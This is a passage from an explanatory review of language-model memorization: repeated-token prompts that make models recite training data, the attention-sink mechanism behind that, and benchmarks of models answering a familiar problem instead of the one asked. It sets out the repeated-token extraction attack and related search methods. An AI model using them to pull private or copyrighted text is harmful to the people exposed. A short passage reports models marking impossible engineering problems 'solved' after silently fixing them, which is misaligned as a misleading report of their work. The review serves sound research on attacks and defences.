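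Ahmed and colleagues extracted nearly complete books without confusing the model. A model that handles a long repetition correctly may therefore still recite training text in response to other prompts.

### The Gemini report of June 2026

*Training Data Vomit*, an article posted on 5 June 2026 on the community pages of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, describes a test of Gemini through Google Search. The author asked Gemini to run a program that would print one letter 1.5 million times, and then to carry on with another task. According to the article, Gemini instead produced machine-learning datasets, web application code and a personal blog post by someone in the UK who struggled with everyday tasks. The author also reports seeing real names, email addresses and logs.

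The article does not match any of this text to a source. It argues that a model could not have invented working code or such a specific and coherent personal account, but models often do both. A coding assistant can write new programs that work because it has learned the rules of the programming language, and a model can write a convincing diary entry for a person who doesn't exist. The code in the article includes a button that opens a billing page, which is a standard feature of commercial websites. Even an email address that belongs to a real person may be a chance combination of a common name and a popular provider.

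In the ChatGPT experiment, the researchers checked 494 divergent outputs by hand and could not find 344 of them anywhere on the web, even though the model had certainly recited training data. Some of the 344 may have come from pages that had disappeared or that search engines didn't cover, but plausible text after a divergence is not enough to show that a model is reciting.

A match would be much better evidence. For the code, the author could search for unusual comments, variable names or mistakes, since many unrelated programs share standard lines. A match of at least 50 tokens in a file older than the model would be hard to explain as coincidence, unless the passage was boilerplate. For the blog post, a search might find the original, with the same events in the same words. This would also identify the person affected and show whether the text had been public. Private logs are harder to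 check, because only Google could search its records and training data.

The source also matters because the article makes two different accusations, describing the output as pretraining data but also blaming a failure to keep users' data separate. If Gemini had shown one user's logs to another because of a fault in Google's systems, the text might never have been in the model's weights. It also isn't clear that the model received a long repetition, since a program can print a million letters without the model reading or writing them.

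The author says Google closed the report as "Intended Behavior", and that the same request later stopped producing such text. The author takes this as proof that Google quietly fixed a leak. But the article says in one place that the fix came almost immediately after the report, and in another that the behaviour faded gradually. A routine update or a new output limit could have had the same effect. Google might also have wanted to stop Gemini from producing pages of irrelevant text, whether or not any of it came from training data. The author labels the day-by-day timeline at the end as satire, so it doesn't help settle the order of events.

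The claim could be true, since Gemini 1.5 Pro had recited passages from 23 documents after long repetitions, but it remains unverified without any match to a source.

### Whether long repetitions reveal prompts

In confirmed extractions, repeated-token inputs have led models to output text such as web pages, books, code and contact details. No documented case appears to involve a genuine system prompt or instructions from post-training.

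In a test that came close to checking for prompt leakage, Dropbox engineers used a template for answering questions about a supplied text. They filled the space for the user's question with 3,500 copies of one word, followed by a question about what context the model had received. GPT-3.5 answered with explicit anatomical details about the health of dogs, which Breitenbach and Wood describe as a hallucination. The repetition made the model worse at reporting its context, at least in this example.

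Nasr and colleagues have stronger evidence about which stage of training their extracted text came from. They gave two models the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had recited. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had originally produced the passages, completed the last 50 tokens exactly in only 3.5 percent of cases, while GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct did so in 75 percent. The two models had probably been fine-tuned differently, so the researchers concluded that both had memorized the passages in pretraining.

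The evidence that ChatGPT recited pretraining data is convincing for the passages the researchers identified. But they recognized recited text by finding it in public pretraining datasets, so they could hardly have identified anything else. OpenAI's private fine-tuning examples would not normally be in those datasets, and if ChatGPT had recited one after repeating a word, the search would have left it unmatched. The experiment therefore doesn't show that long repetitions never bring out training instructions.

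There are still reasons to expect such leaks to be rare. A model that no longer tracks its context would have difficulty copying a system prompt from it. It could still recite instructions memorized in training, but if it has gone back to continuing web documents, it lacks the chat template that would cue them.

A researcher could test both possibilities by adding a long repetition to the random-code test for copying and running the same repetition on OLMo 2. Because OLMo 2's post-training data is public, the researcher could check the output against it and identify the kind of text that could not be recognized in the ChatGPT experiment.

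## Why repetition makes a model lose its instructions

The researchers who ran the 2023 ChatGPT experiment could only guess why repeating one word made the model abandon its task. The best explanation so far involves attention sinks, the early tokens that receive an outsized share of a model's attention. A long run of one token can make many positions look like the start of a text, where there are no instructions to follow. Yona and colleagues traced this fault in four small open models in March 2025. Their account explains how a model loses its task much better than why it would then recite training data.

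### Attention sinks

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how researchers discovered attention sinks while trying to make models process long texts with less memory. They kept only the most recent tokens in memory, and the model's predictions became far worse as soon as the first few tokens were dropped. The problem went away when they always kept four of those first tokens.

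*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measured how common attention sinks are, counting a head as having one if the first token received more than 30 percent of its attention on average. In ordinary text, 99 percent of heads in LLaMA3-8B had a sink, compared with 92 percent in LLaMA2-7B and 77 percent in GPT2-XL. When the input was a random string of tokens, 91 percent of heads in LLaMA3-8B still had one, so the first token's position matters more than its meaning. The chat version of LLaMA3-8B had almost the same share of heads with sinks as the base version, which suggests that post-training leaves sinks largely intact.

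Sinks probably arise because a head's attention shares have to add up to one. The first token's value vector is unusually small, so attention placed there changes very little. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion weights with attention whose shares didn't have to add up to one, no sinks appeared. Sinks may also stop information at different positions from mixing too quickly, according to a proposal described in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025).

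### How a model marks the first token

Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. Yona and colleagues found that the first attention layer of LLaMA-2 uses this fact to identify the first token. In that layer, a token's query matches its own key poorly, so a token gives most of its attention to other tokens when there are any, and its output is a mixture of their values. The first token's output contains only its own value, which marks it as the first.

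The next step depends on neurons, small units in the part of a layer that follows attention. Each neuron computes one number from the state at a position, multiplies a fixed pattern by that number, and adds the result to the state. In the models Yona and colleagues studied, one or two neurons in the second or third layer responded to the mark and made the first token's state extremely large. Later layers gave that token most of their attention. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that sinks appear after the layer where the first token's state suddenly grows.

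Later tokens attend to the first token because its key points in a direction that closely matches their queries. A few very large numbers in the first token's state produce that direction. The model rescales each state before computing its key, but these numbers still dominate the state afterward. Size alone does not attract the attention, since Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is smaller than average.

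Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested the marking step by forcing the 16th token of ordinary text to attend only to itself. The share of heads in which this token acted as a sink rose from under 1 percent to 84 percent in Llama-2-7B and 74 percent in Llama-3.2-3B. It rose from zero to about half in Qwen2-7B and Pythia-1B, but only from 4 to 15 percent in Mistral-7B. Intervening in only three early layers produced at least 90 percent of the full effect, while intervening in middle or late layers had almost no effect.

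This is strong evidence that a token can get the mark by attending only to itself. The researchers also changed the position number attached to the first token's key, which made little difference.

### Why repeated tokens receive the same mark

If a sequence contains only copies of one token, every copy has the same value vector in the first layer. Any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so a position's output is the same however it divides its attention. That output matches the first token's, which can attend only to itself, so every position gets the mark of a first token.

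Gu and colleagues prove that copies of a repeated token have identical states in models that use the most common methods of representing position. With repeated tokens, the share of heads with a sink at the first token fell to zero in the LLaMA and Mistral models. All the copies had the enlarged states typical of a sink, so no single copy stood out. If 64 identical tokens share attention equally, the first receives about 7 percent on average, far below the 30 percent threshold for counting as a sink. GPT2-XL still had a first-token sink in 62 percent of heads, probably because it adds position information to the tokens, which makes the copies different.

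*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found similar behaviour in BLOOM and the more recent Qwen3-4B. When all the tokens were the same, their states, queries, keys and values became nearly uniform in size, and every position resembled a sink.

In practice, a repetition usually follows an instruction, and Kiya and colleagues show that the instruction's different tokens initially protect the model. When they put one different token at the front of a 64-token sequence, the copies after it no longer had enlarged states in three of the five models. Results for Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B depended more on the choice of tokens. A short run is therefore not enough to imitate the start of a text, but a longer run can be.

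### The convergence theorem

Yona and colleagues analyzed inputs in which a fixed number of tokens, such as an instruction, is followed by $n$ copies of one token. They proved that as $n$ grows without limit, the model's state at the last copy approaches the state that the token would have if it were the entire input. The proof assumes that position information affects only queries and keys and stays within fixed bounds. It also assumes that a small change in a layer's input cannot cause an arbitrarily large change in its output.

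The main step is short. Let the instruction have $k$ tokens with values $v_1$ to $v_k$, and let $v$ be the value of the repeated token. If the last copy gives the instruction tokens shares $a_1$ to $a_k$, which add up to $s$, its attention output differs from that of a lone token by

$$\left\|\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_jv_j + (1-s)v - v\right\| \leq 2rs \leq \frac{2rke^\delta}{n}$$

where $r$ is the size of the largest value and $\delta$ depends on how far apart the attention scores can be. The instruction's length stays fixed while the run grows, so doubling the number of copies halves this upper limit.

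The formula covers one layer. The paper's proof extends the result to models with any number of layers, but it tracks only the last copy of the repeated token. Later layers also draw on earlier copies, which may still differ from a lone token. The conclusion still holds because those early copies make up a shrinking part of the run as it grows, though the states may converge a little more slowly than the formula suggests.

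A simple case shows the scale of the effect. Suppose an instruction has 10 tokens, 500 copies of a word follow it, and every token gets the same attention score. The instruction receives

$$\frac{10}{10+500} \approx 0.0196$$

or about 2 percent of the attention. By the formula above, it can change the attention output by at most about 4 percent of the size of the largest value.

Real attention scores vary, and a trained model can give important words much more attention. If each instruction token got 50 times the weight of a copy, the instruction would receive half the attention after 500 copies and still get 9 percent after 5,000. The example also covers only one head in one layer, whereas an instruction can influence the answer through many heads and layers.

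Dilution alone can't explain the fault, because 500 words of ordinary prose would dilute the instruction just as much, and models routinely follow instructions placed before long documents. Ordinary prose gives the model a mixture of values, whereas repetition fills the remaining 98 percent with one value, which makes the position resemble a first token.

Yona and colleagues observed this convergence in LLaMA-2 well within the model's normal context length. They tested four words separately, giving the model a short prefix followed by 500 copies of the word. By the end of each run, the output of the first attention layer was close to its output for the word alone. The theorem doesn't give a useful minimum number of copies because its upper limit can be very loose.

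The theorem could help explain why only single-token words worked in the ChatGPT experiment, because a two-token word repeated many times still gives the model a mixture of two values. But the theorem cannot be the full explanation, because Dropbox succeeded with repeated two-token strings.

Small numbers of copies can affect a model in other ways. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated a word up to 30 times and measured its probability in a new sentence. In all 13 models tested, extra copies eventually made the word less likely, averaged across words. In the conventional models that Wang examined internally, each copy received less attention as the number grew, but the copies together received more. Wang does not claim that the same mechanism makes a model lose its instructions.

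### Testing and repairing the circuit

Yona and colleagues tested whether the neurons they had identified caused the enlarged states by setting the neurons' output to zero and giving the models long runs of repeated tokens. The states became much smaller for both the token that marks the beginning of a text and the repeated tokens, which is causal evidence that the same neurons enlarge both. The test did not measure whether the models followed their instructions.

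The number of copies needed to create a sink varied widely. The researchers then tried a targeted patch and measured its effect on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Model | Copies needed | Neurons identified | Change in test scores after the patch, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 450 | 1 | −1.83 to +0.26 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,000 | 2 | −0.18 to +0.97 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 | 2 | Not reported |
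| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,200 | 2 | −1.11 to −0.48 |

The choice of token also matters. In LLaMA-2, repeating some tokens did not create sinks at all, and the researchers don't know why.

The patch leaves the first token's sink in place, because the model needs it. At every later position, it replaces the neuron's activity with the activity at the second token, which is normally too low to create a sink. It does the same for each new token the model generates. The patch assumes that the second token is an ordinary one.

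Yona and colleagues call the side effects negligible, which is fair for LLaMA-2. Mistral's scores fell on all five tests, but by at most about one point. LLaMA-1's largest drop was on a test of truthfulness, from 31.2 to 29.4 percent. The published scores have no margins of error, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

The evidence that the patch prevents divergence is weaker. It consists of example outputs, including two from LLaMA-1, rather than a success rate over many prompts. The researchers say that the patch does not remove the underlying vulnerability. The convergence theorem applies whether or not a model has sink neurons, so a long enough run of repeated tokens could still make the model lose its instruction, even though the patch stops the states from growing.

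A sequence of different tokens can also have the same effect as exact repetition. In LLaMA-2, different heads in the first layer handle different groups of tokens. For many tokens, one head's output is enough to show whether the token comes first. A sequence of different tokens from the same group can disrupt that head's output, and the tokens then get the same large states as copies of a repeated token. The researchers predicted this effect from how the heads worked, which supports the proposed mechanism. However, they found this arrangement only in LLaMA-2, so other models may detect the first token differently.

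Newer models may also handle sinks differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss has a separate learned parameter that can absorb spare attention. MiniMax's developers tried the same idea, according to *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026). The parameter replaced the first token as the main sink in some heads but not in others, and they left it out of their final design. Another approach lets a head reduce its own output, which removes the need for a sink. The numbers of copies in the table are therefore a poor guide to how many a current commercial model can handle.

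### Uncertainty before recited text

*Retracing the Past* examines what happens just before a model recites training text. The study measures how uncertain the model is about the next token by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token and 3 bits if it considers eight tokens equally likely.

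The researchers gave 500 prompts to LLaMA 2 70B, each asking it to repeat a token. It diverged in 78 percent of cases. In one of them, it recited Psalm 23, and its uncertainty stayed high for several tokens before the psalm began. The researchers report that its uncertainty was sometimes also high when it produced meaningless output or kept repeating, though usually less so and for a shorter time.

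The repetition tests provide very few examples of this pattern. Only 0.2 percent of LLaMA 2's responses to repetition prompts contained an exact match of 50 tokens.

The study's numerical comparison comes from other kinds of prompt. With random tokens as input, average uncertainty was 6.64 bits over the five tokens before a recited passage, equivalent to choosing among about 100 equally likely tokens. In outputs without recitation, it was 6.10 bits over the first five tokens, equivalent to about 69 tokens. The gap was larger for models that the researchers fine-tuned and then prompted with Wikipedia snippets, with averages of 7.21 bits before recitation and 3.81 bits without it.

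These comparisons don't isolate what is special about recitation, because one figure comes from the tokens just before a passage and the other from the start of an output. Uncertainty may rise whenever a model changes subject, whether or not it then recites anything. A better control would be changes of subject that did not lead to recited text.

The researchers consider high uncertainty necessary but not sufficient for this kind of extraction. It can't be necessary for all recitation, because a model given the first half of a memorized passage may predict every token in the second half with near certainty.

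They then tested whether making a model uncertain would increase extraction. A computer search adjusted a short string of tokens until the model was as uncertain as possible, on average, about each token in the string. The model then continued from it. The table gives the percentage of 500 outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens found in public pretraining data:

| Base model | Repeated token | Random tokens | Tokens chosen to raise uncertainty |
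|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 65B | 0.0 | 7.4 | 16.0 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.2 | 10.8 | 22.2 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.0 | 1.2 | 6.0 |

The search clearly increased extraction, since the chosen strings worked better than random ones. It's less clear that the model's uncertainty was the reason, because the search also changed the tokens in the input, and some of them may have resembled the openings of memorized web pages. Testing equally strange strings that left the model less uncertain would help separate the two explanations.

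The method alone had little effect on a chat model. For LLaMA 2-Chat 70B, the extraction rate was 1.2 percent with both random and chosen tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions paired with wrong answers, to weaken its post-training and confuse it further. The rate rose to 2.4 percent with random tokens and 3.0 percent with chosen ones, a difference of only three outputs in 500, so most of the increase came from fine-tuning. Prompts asking for repetition produced no exact matches in any of the three chat models tested.

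### From repetition to recited training data

The argument linking repetition to leaked training data is that a long repetition weakens the instruction's effect on the model, the model then goes back to predicting text as it did in pretraining, and some of the text it predicts is memorized.

There is good evidence that repetition weakens the instruction, at least inside small open models. The theorem shows that a long enough run of repeated tokens must make the effect of any earlier text negligible. Experiments that changed attention or switched off neurons show how the model's internal states for the repeated tokens come to resemble its state for a first token. The evidence linking these states to the model's behaviour is weaker and comes mainly from the patch's example outputs. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the tests on the version of ChatGPT that recited so much text, because its weights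 are not public.

The evidence that repetition returns a model to its pretraining behaviour is mostly correlational. In pretraining, developers commonly join many documents into one sequence, separated by special tokens. The researchers behind the ChatGPT experiment suspected that models learn to ignore everything before such a token, and that a repeated word has a similar effect. In LLaMA 7B, they found that the final layer's queries for a repeated token became increasingly similar to its query for the token that marks the beginning of a text. Random prompts did not have this effect. But the researchers did not alter the queries to see whether the model's behaviour changed, and LLaMA 7B diverged without reciting training data.

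The fine-tuning experiment on GPT-4 is causal evidence that returning a chat model to text prediction can expose what the model has memorized, but it does not show that repetition also returns a model to text prediction.

The theorem also suggests that the fallback is incomplete, because it predicts that the model will behave as if its input were a single copy of the repeated word rather than empty. The word could then influence what comes next, as the first word of a document would. This may partly explain why repeating some words extracted so much more from ChatGPT than repeating others, and why repeating "poem" could lead to poetry.

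Evidence for the final step, from text prediction to recited text, is limited. Yona and colleagues say it remains unclear how sinks lead to leakage. Their main example is a passage about 3D printing that Pythia-12B wrote after 50 copies of a short word. They describe it as a rephrasing of a page in the model's training data, but many pages explain 3D printing in similar terms, so the passage is weak evidence of memorization. Fifty copies is also far fewer than the other models needed to form sinks, so the repetition may have affected Pythia in some other way.

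When a model diverges, it usually writes new text, because memorized passages are a small part of what it can produce. To recite one, it has to produce an opening that leads into the passage and then follow the original wording for dozens of tokens. Choosing a different token at an uncertain point can lead it away from the passage. In 500 attempts, LLaMA 2 70B diverged about 390 times and recited a passage of at least 50 tokens once.

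How often a model recites after diverging should therefore depend on how much it has memorized and how easily ordinary text prediction leads into those passages. Barmina and colleagues tested Olmo 3 with no prompt. Running a long repetition on the same model and comparing how often it recites in each case would show how closely divergence resembles generating text without a prompt.

ChatGPT may have recited so much because it had memorized more text. The researchers who tested it suggested that OpenAI might have trained the underlying model on the same data many times, which would increase memorization. OpenAI has not published the details needed to check this.

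## Answering a familiar problem instead of the one asked

A model given a slightly altered version of a well-known problem may solve the original instead, an error called template substitution. The answer can have correct arithmetic and clear steps, and its wording can be entirely new, so a search for recited text would miss it.

### The drifting boat

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, use a school exercise about a boat as an example. The boat sails at 15 km/h in still water, the current flows at 3 km/h, and the boat takes 8 hours to sail downstream from A to B. How long does it take to return? The boat travels downstream at 18 km/h, so the distance is 144 km. It returns upstream at 12 km/h, which takes 12 hours.

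The researchers then changed the question so that the boat drifts from A to B. A drifting boat moves only as fast as the current, so the distance is 3 × 8 = 24 km and the return takes 2 hours. OpenAI's o1 still answered 12 hours, because it added the boat's own speed to the current's. It made the same mistake when the boat was "floating", but not when the question used both words.

The sign of template substitution is a wrong answer that would be right for the familiar problem. This differs from a miscalculation, such as working out the 24 km correctly and then dividing wrongly, and from an invented fact, such as a made-up wind speed. It also differs from verbatim recitation, which would have reproduced a textbook's wording, because o1 may have written every sentence afresh.

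### RoR-Bench

RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language test that Yan and colleagues published in April 2025, contains 215 pairs of problems like this one, 158 in text and 57 with an image. Seventeen annotators collected brain teasers and children's puzzles from the internet and altered each one. They had to keep the wording as close as possible to the original but change how the problem is solved, so just replacing one number with another was not allowed. Each altered problem also had to have only one reasonable answer. Six moderators checked the pairs.

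The researchers tested 23 language models on the text problems, five times each. GPT-4o compared each answer with the answer key and marked it right or wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. The last column covers the 32 altered problems that have no solution.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with an instruction to read literally | Unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
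| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 | 3.1 |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 | 13.8 |
| OpenAI o3-mini-high | 86.0 | 24.9 | 31.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 | 13.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 | 10.6 |

The best models lost about 60 percentage points, which the paper describes as 60 percent. DeepSeek-R1 lost 64 points, nearly three-quarters of its original score. The average loss across all the models was 52 points.

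Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, made little difference on the altered problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26.8 percent without it and 25.1 percent with it. Repeated attempts helped somewhat, but DeepSeek-R1 still failed 65 percent of the altered problems on all five tries.

In one of the unsolvable problems, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive away from each other, and the task is to find when they will meet. In the original, they drive towards each other and meet after 300 ÷ (60 + 70), or about 2.3, hours. In the altered version they never meet. DeepSeek-R1 gave the right answer to unsolvable problems in 5 of 160 attempts, and o1 in 22. But these problems explain only a small part of the overall gap. Without them, DeepSeek-R1 would have scored about 28 percent on the altered problems and o1 about 34 percent.

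A model might reasonably take an odd question for a typing error and answer what the user probably meant. To test this, the researchers told the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow the literal wording. Scores on the altered problems rose by about 5 points on average, so mistaking the changes for typing errors explains some of the failures but far from all. Scores also rose on the unsolvable problems, even though the instruction is a little misleading there, since a "correct" problem normally has a solution.

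The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9 to 44.4 percent. When asked whether a coin game was fair, for example, the model responded that the question had not defined fairness.

The models made the same kind of error on the image problems. GPT-4.5's score fell from 91.2 to 17.9 percent and o1's from 90.2 to 18.6 percent. Many of the images came from illustrations of famous visual effects, and the researchers noticed that these OpenAI models often began by naming the effect. Scores fell less for models that did this less often, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

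RoR-Bench counts all wrong answers alike, so its scores don't show how many would have been right for the original problem. Some of the altered problems may be harder than the originals, but that can't explain the errors on the boat and car problems, whose altered versions need less arithmetic.

### Irrelevant numbers

A model can also go wrong because a question contains irrelevant information. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant sentences to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. One problem is to work out Josh's profit on a house he buys and repairs. They inserted either "He keeps running to exercise" or "He runs 60 meters each sprint".

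Most of the 13 models ignored a single sentence without a number. A single sentence with a number did more harm, especially to small models, and the harm grew as the researchers added more. At the highest level, a problem contained twice as many irrelevant sentences as original ones. These are some of the results on GSM8K, in percent:

| Model | Original | One sentence with a number | Highest level |
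|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1 | 84.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63.5 | 47.5 | 12.0 |

o3's error rate more than doubled, from 2.6 to 6.1 percent. On AIME25, a set of difficult competition problems, its score fell from 88.7 to 80.7 percent at the highest level.

These errors are related to template substitution but not quite the same. School problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't need, so a model that has learned to use every number will usually be right. Its errors come from applying this general habit rather than reproducing the memorized solution to a particular problem. The inserted sentences also came from other GSM8K problems, so they may sometimes have seemed relevant.

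Sun and colleagues also deleted the sentence that asks the question. The models still gave the expected answer 20 to 40 percent of the time. The researchers take this as a sign of memory or pattern matching, but in many cases the missing question is easy to guess. One problem gives what Josh paid for a house, what he spent on repairs and how much its value rose, and most people would work out his profit without being asked.

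### Twenty-two errors in 280 answers

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *League of LLMs*, looked for template substitution in problems that were not designed as traps. They had eight models write difficult mathematics questions for one another, answer them and grade the answers. There were five rounds of eight questions, and seven models answered each question, for a total of 280 answers. The researchers classed 22 of these (7.9 percent) as "memorization-based answering", in which a model mistakes a question for a classic one and applies the classic method.

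This rate is more relevant to ordinary use than RoR-Bench's, because nobody chose the questions to resemble famous problems with different solutions. But the count is reliable only if the classic method doesn't apply to the cases counted, and it does apply in the paper's main example.

The question concerns the series

$$F(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(-1)^{S_3(n)}}{n^s}$$

where $S_3(n)$ is the sum of the digits of $n$ written in base 3. It asks for the value at $s=0$ after extending the function beyond the range in which the series converges. DeepSeek-R1 tried to turn the series into a product over the prime numbers, as mathematicians do with the Riemann zeta function $\zeta(s)$, and got a wrong answer. Guo and colleagues say that this technique doesn't apply here.

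In fact it does. Every power of 3 is odd, so the base-3 digits of a number add up to an odd total exactly when the number itself is odd. The signs in the series therefore simply alternate, and for $s$ above 1

$$F(s) = -(1-2^{1-s})\,\zeta(s) = -(1-2^{1-s})\prod_{p}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

where the product runs over the primes. Since $\zeta(0)=-\tfrac{1}{2}$, the answer is $F(0)=-\tfrac{1}{2}$. DeepSeek-R1 made a mistake somewhere, but recognizing a relative of the zeta function was a good start. The example makes the figure of 22 less trustworthy, although the other 21 cases may be sound.

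### Riddles and probability puzzles in 2026

The RoR-Bench scores are out of date, since the newest models tested are from early 2025. Later studies show that some newer models still make the same kind of mistake, but these studies used other problems, so they don't measure how much of the 60-point gap remains.

In *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket. The answer is that the last person took the basket with the egg in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left over.

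Nine models answered each riddle ten times, without extended reasoning. On average they got 84.9 percent of the real riddles right and 50.7 percent of the altered ones. Differences between models were large:

| Model | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 10 points, so a strong model can avoid most of these errors even without extended reasoning. But more capable models don't always make fewer of them. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on the real riddles and far worse on the altered ones.

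Unlike RoR-Bench, the study also classified the errors. In 90.8 percent of wrong answers to altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick. Another language model classified the answers, but its labels closely matched those of a person who coded 240 of them. This is good evidence that the models followed the form of a riddle despite its content. They didn't necessarily give the original riddle's answer, because a model could also invent a new trick.

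Brain teasers fool people too, so Fascendini and colleagues gave the same riddles to 100 adults, who got 50.5 percent of the real riddles and 80.5 percent of the altered ones right. Comparing people with models on the real riddles is unfair to people, because the researchers excluded answers from anyone who already knew the riddle and could not do the same for the models. The comparison is fairer on the altered riddles, where most of the models did much worse than people.

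In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models on probability problems, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 96 percent on 50 textbook exercises and 59 percent on 20 problems designed to mislead intuition. GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored highest on the misleading problems, at 84 percent.

Accuracy also fell by more than 20 percent on average when the researchers disguised classic paradoxes without changing the mathematics. This is the reverse of template substitution, because the familiar solution was still correct but the models failed to use it.

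One of their problems does test for template substitution. It alters the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize, and the contestant should switch to the remaining door. In the altered version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable "golden" sheep, and the contestant wants the golden sheep. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens one of the two doors the contestant didn't choose, picking at random if both hide sheep, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

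If the contestant first chose the golden sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant chose the car, he had a one-in-two chance of doing so. If the contestant chose the ordinary sheep, he could not have revealed it. The probability that the first choice was right is therefore

$$\frac{\tfrac13\cdot 1}{\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot 0}=\frac{2}{3}$$

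and the contestant should keep the first door. Several models advised switching. This is one problem and the paper doesn't say how many models failed it, so it illustrates the error without showing how common it is.

*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but on unaltered puzzles. All nine models scored 6 to 24 points lower on the most recent puzzles than on those posted in 2020 or earlier. The newer puzzles may be harder, so the drop doesn't show that the models relied on familiar solutions to the old ones.

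### Engineering calculations

Engineers also work from standard methods, but a method that suits most beams may be wrong for a particular one. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on mechanics problems in September and October 2026. A program generated the problems with new numbers, so the models could have remembered the textbook methods but not the answers.

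One set of 25 problems combined effects that textbook shortcuts treat separately, such as elastic bending in some parts of a beam and permanent deformation in others. The researchers calculated each shortcut's answer and kept only problems where the shortcut got at least one required value wrong by more than 10 percent. In a trial problem about a curved strip, the shortcut came within 0.3 percent of the correct force but was off by 68 percent on the bending moment at the clamp, so checking only the force would have missed the error.

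GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in each of three runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 13. Most of the wrong answers from models in this middle range matched one of the known shortcuts. This is unusually direct evidence of template substitution in technical work, because the researchers had calculated in advance the answers that the familiar method would give. The weakest models solved none, and most of their errors matched no shortcut.

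Yang and Wang also made 30 pairs of problems, each with one physically impossible version. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge shows the end 2.84 mm lower than before. The models could mark each problem "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt contained no warning about impossible problems.

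GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Sonnet 5 rejected 3. Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of 90. In 11 of those 12, the model pointed out the contradiction, solved a corrected version of the problem and still marked the original as solved. In the beam problem, Fable 5.1 set the gauge reading aside and calculated the lift.

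This failure differs from o1's on the boat problem. An engineer who reads Fable's explanation will see that it answered a corrected version of the problem, but software that checks only for the word "solved" will not detect this.

The rejection scores also varied between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 in a run about a day later, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had changed. When the answer format let the models mark a problem "flawed" and required them to describe the defect, Opus 5 rejected all 30, but Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the valid problems instead of 24.

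### Medical diagnosis

A patient can resemble a familiar, typical case of a disease but have one unusual symptom that points to a different diagnosis. Psychologists call the tendency to stick to a familiar solution the Einstellung effect. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 systems for this effect, including general models, medical models and two AI agents.

The researchers started from a public collection of patient cases covering 49 diseases and selected those in which two diagnoses were almost equally probable. A language model then rewrote each case, replacing the findings that favoured the first disease with findings that favoured the second and leaving the rest of the patient's account unchanged. This produced 5,383 pairs of original and rewritten cases. Four physicians examined 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1 percent of them valid.

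The main measure, the Bias Trap Rate, counts only pairs in which the model diagnosed the original case correctly:

$$R_{\text{bias}} = \frac{\text{altered cases given the original diagnosis}}{\text{original cases diagnosed correctly}}$$

A model that diagnosed 80 original cases correctly and gave the same diagnosis for 40 of their altered versions would have a rate of 50 percent. This measure is more specific than RoR-Bench's score because it counts a wrong answer only if that answer was correct for the original case.

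Chen and colleagues report high rates of this error even for leading models that did well on the original cases. GPT-5 ignored the decisive symptom altogether in more than 35 percent of its errors. In others, it mentioned the symptom but analysed it too little, or explained it away to keep the original diagnosis.

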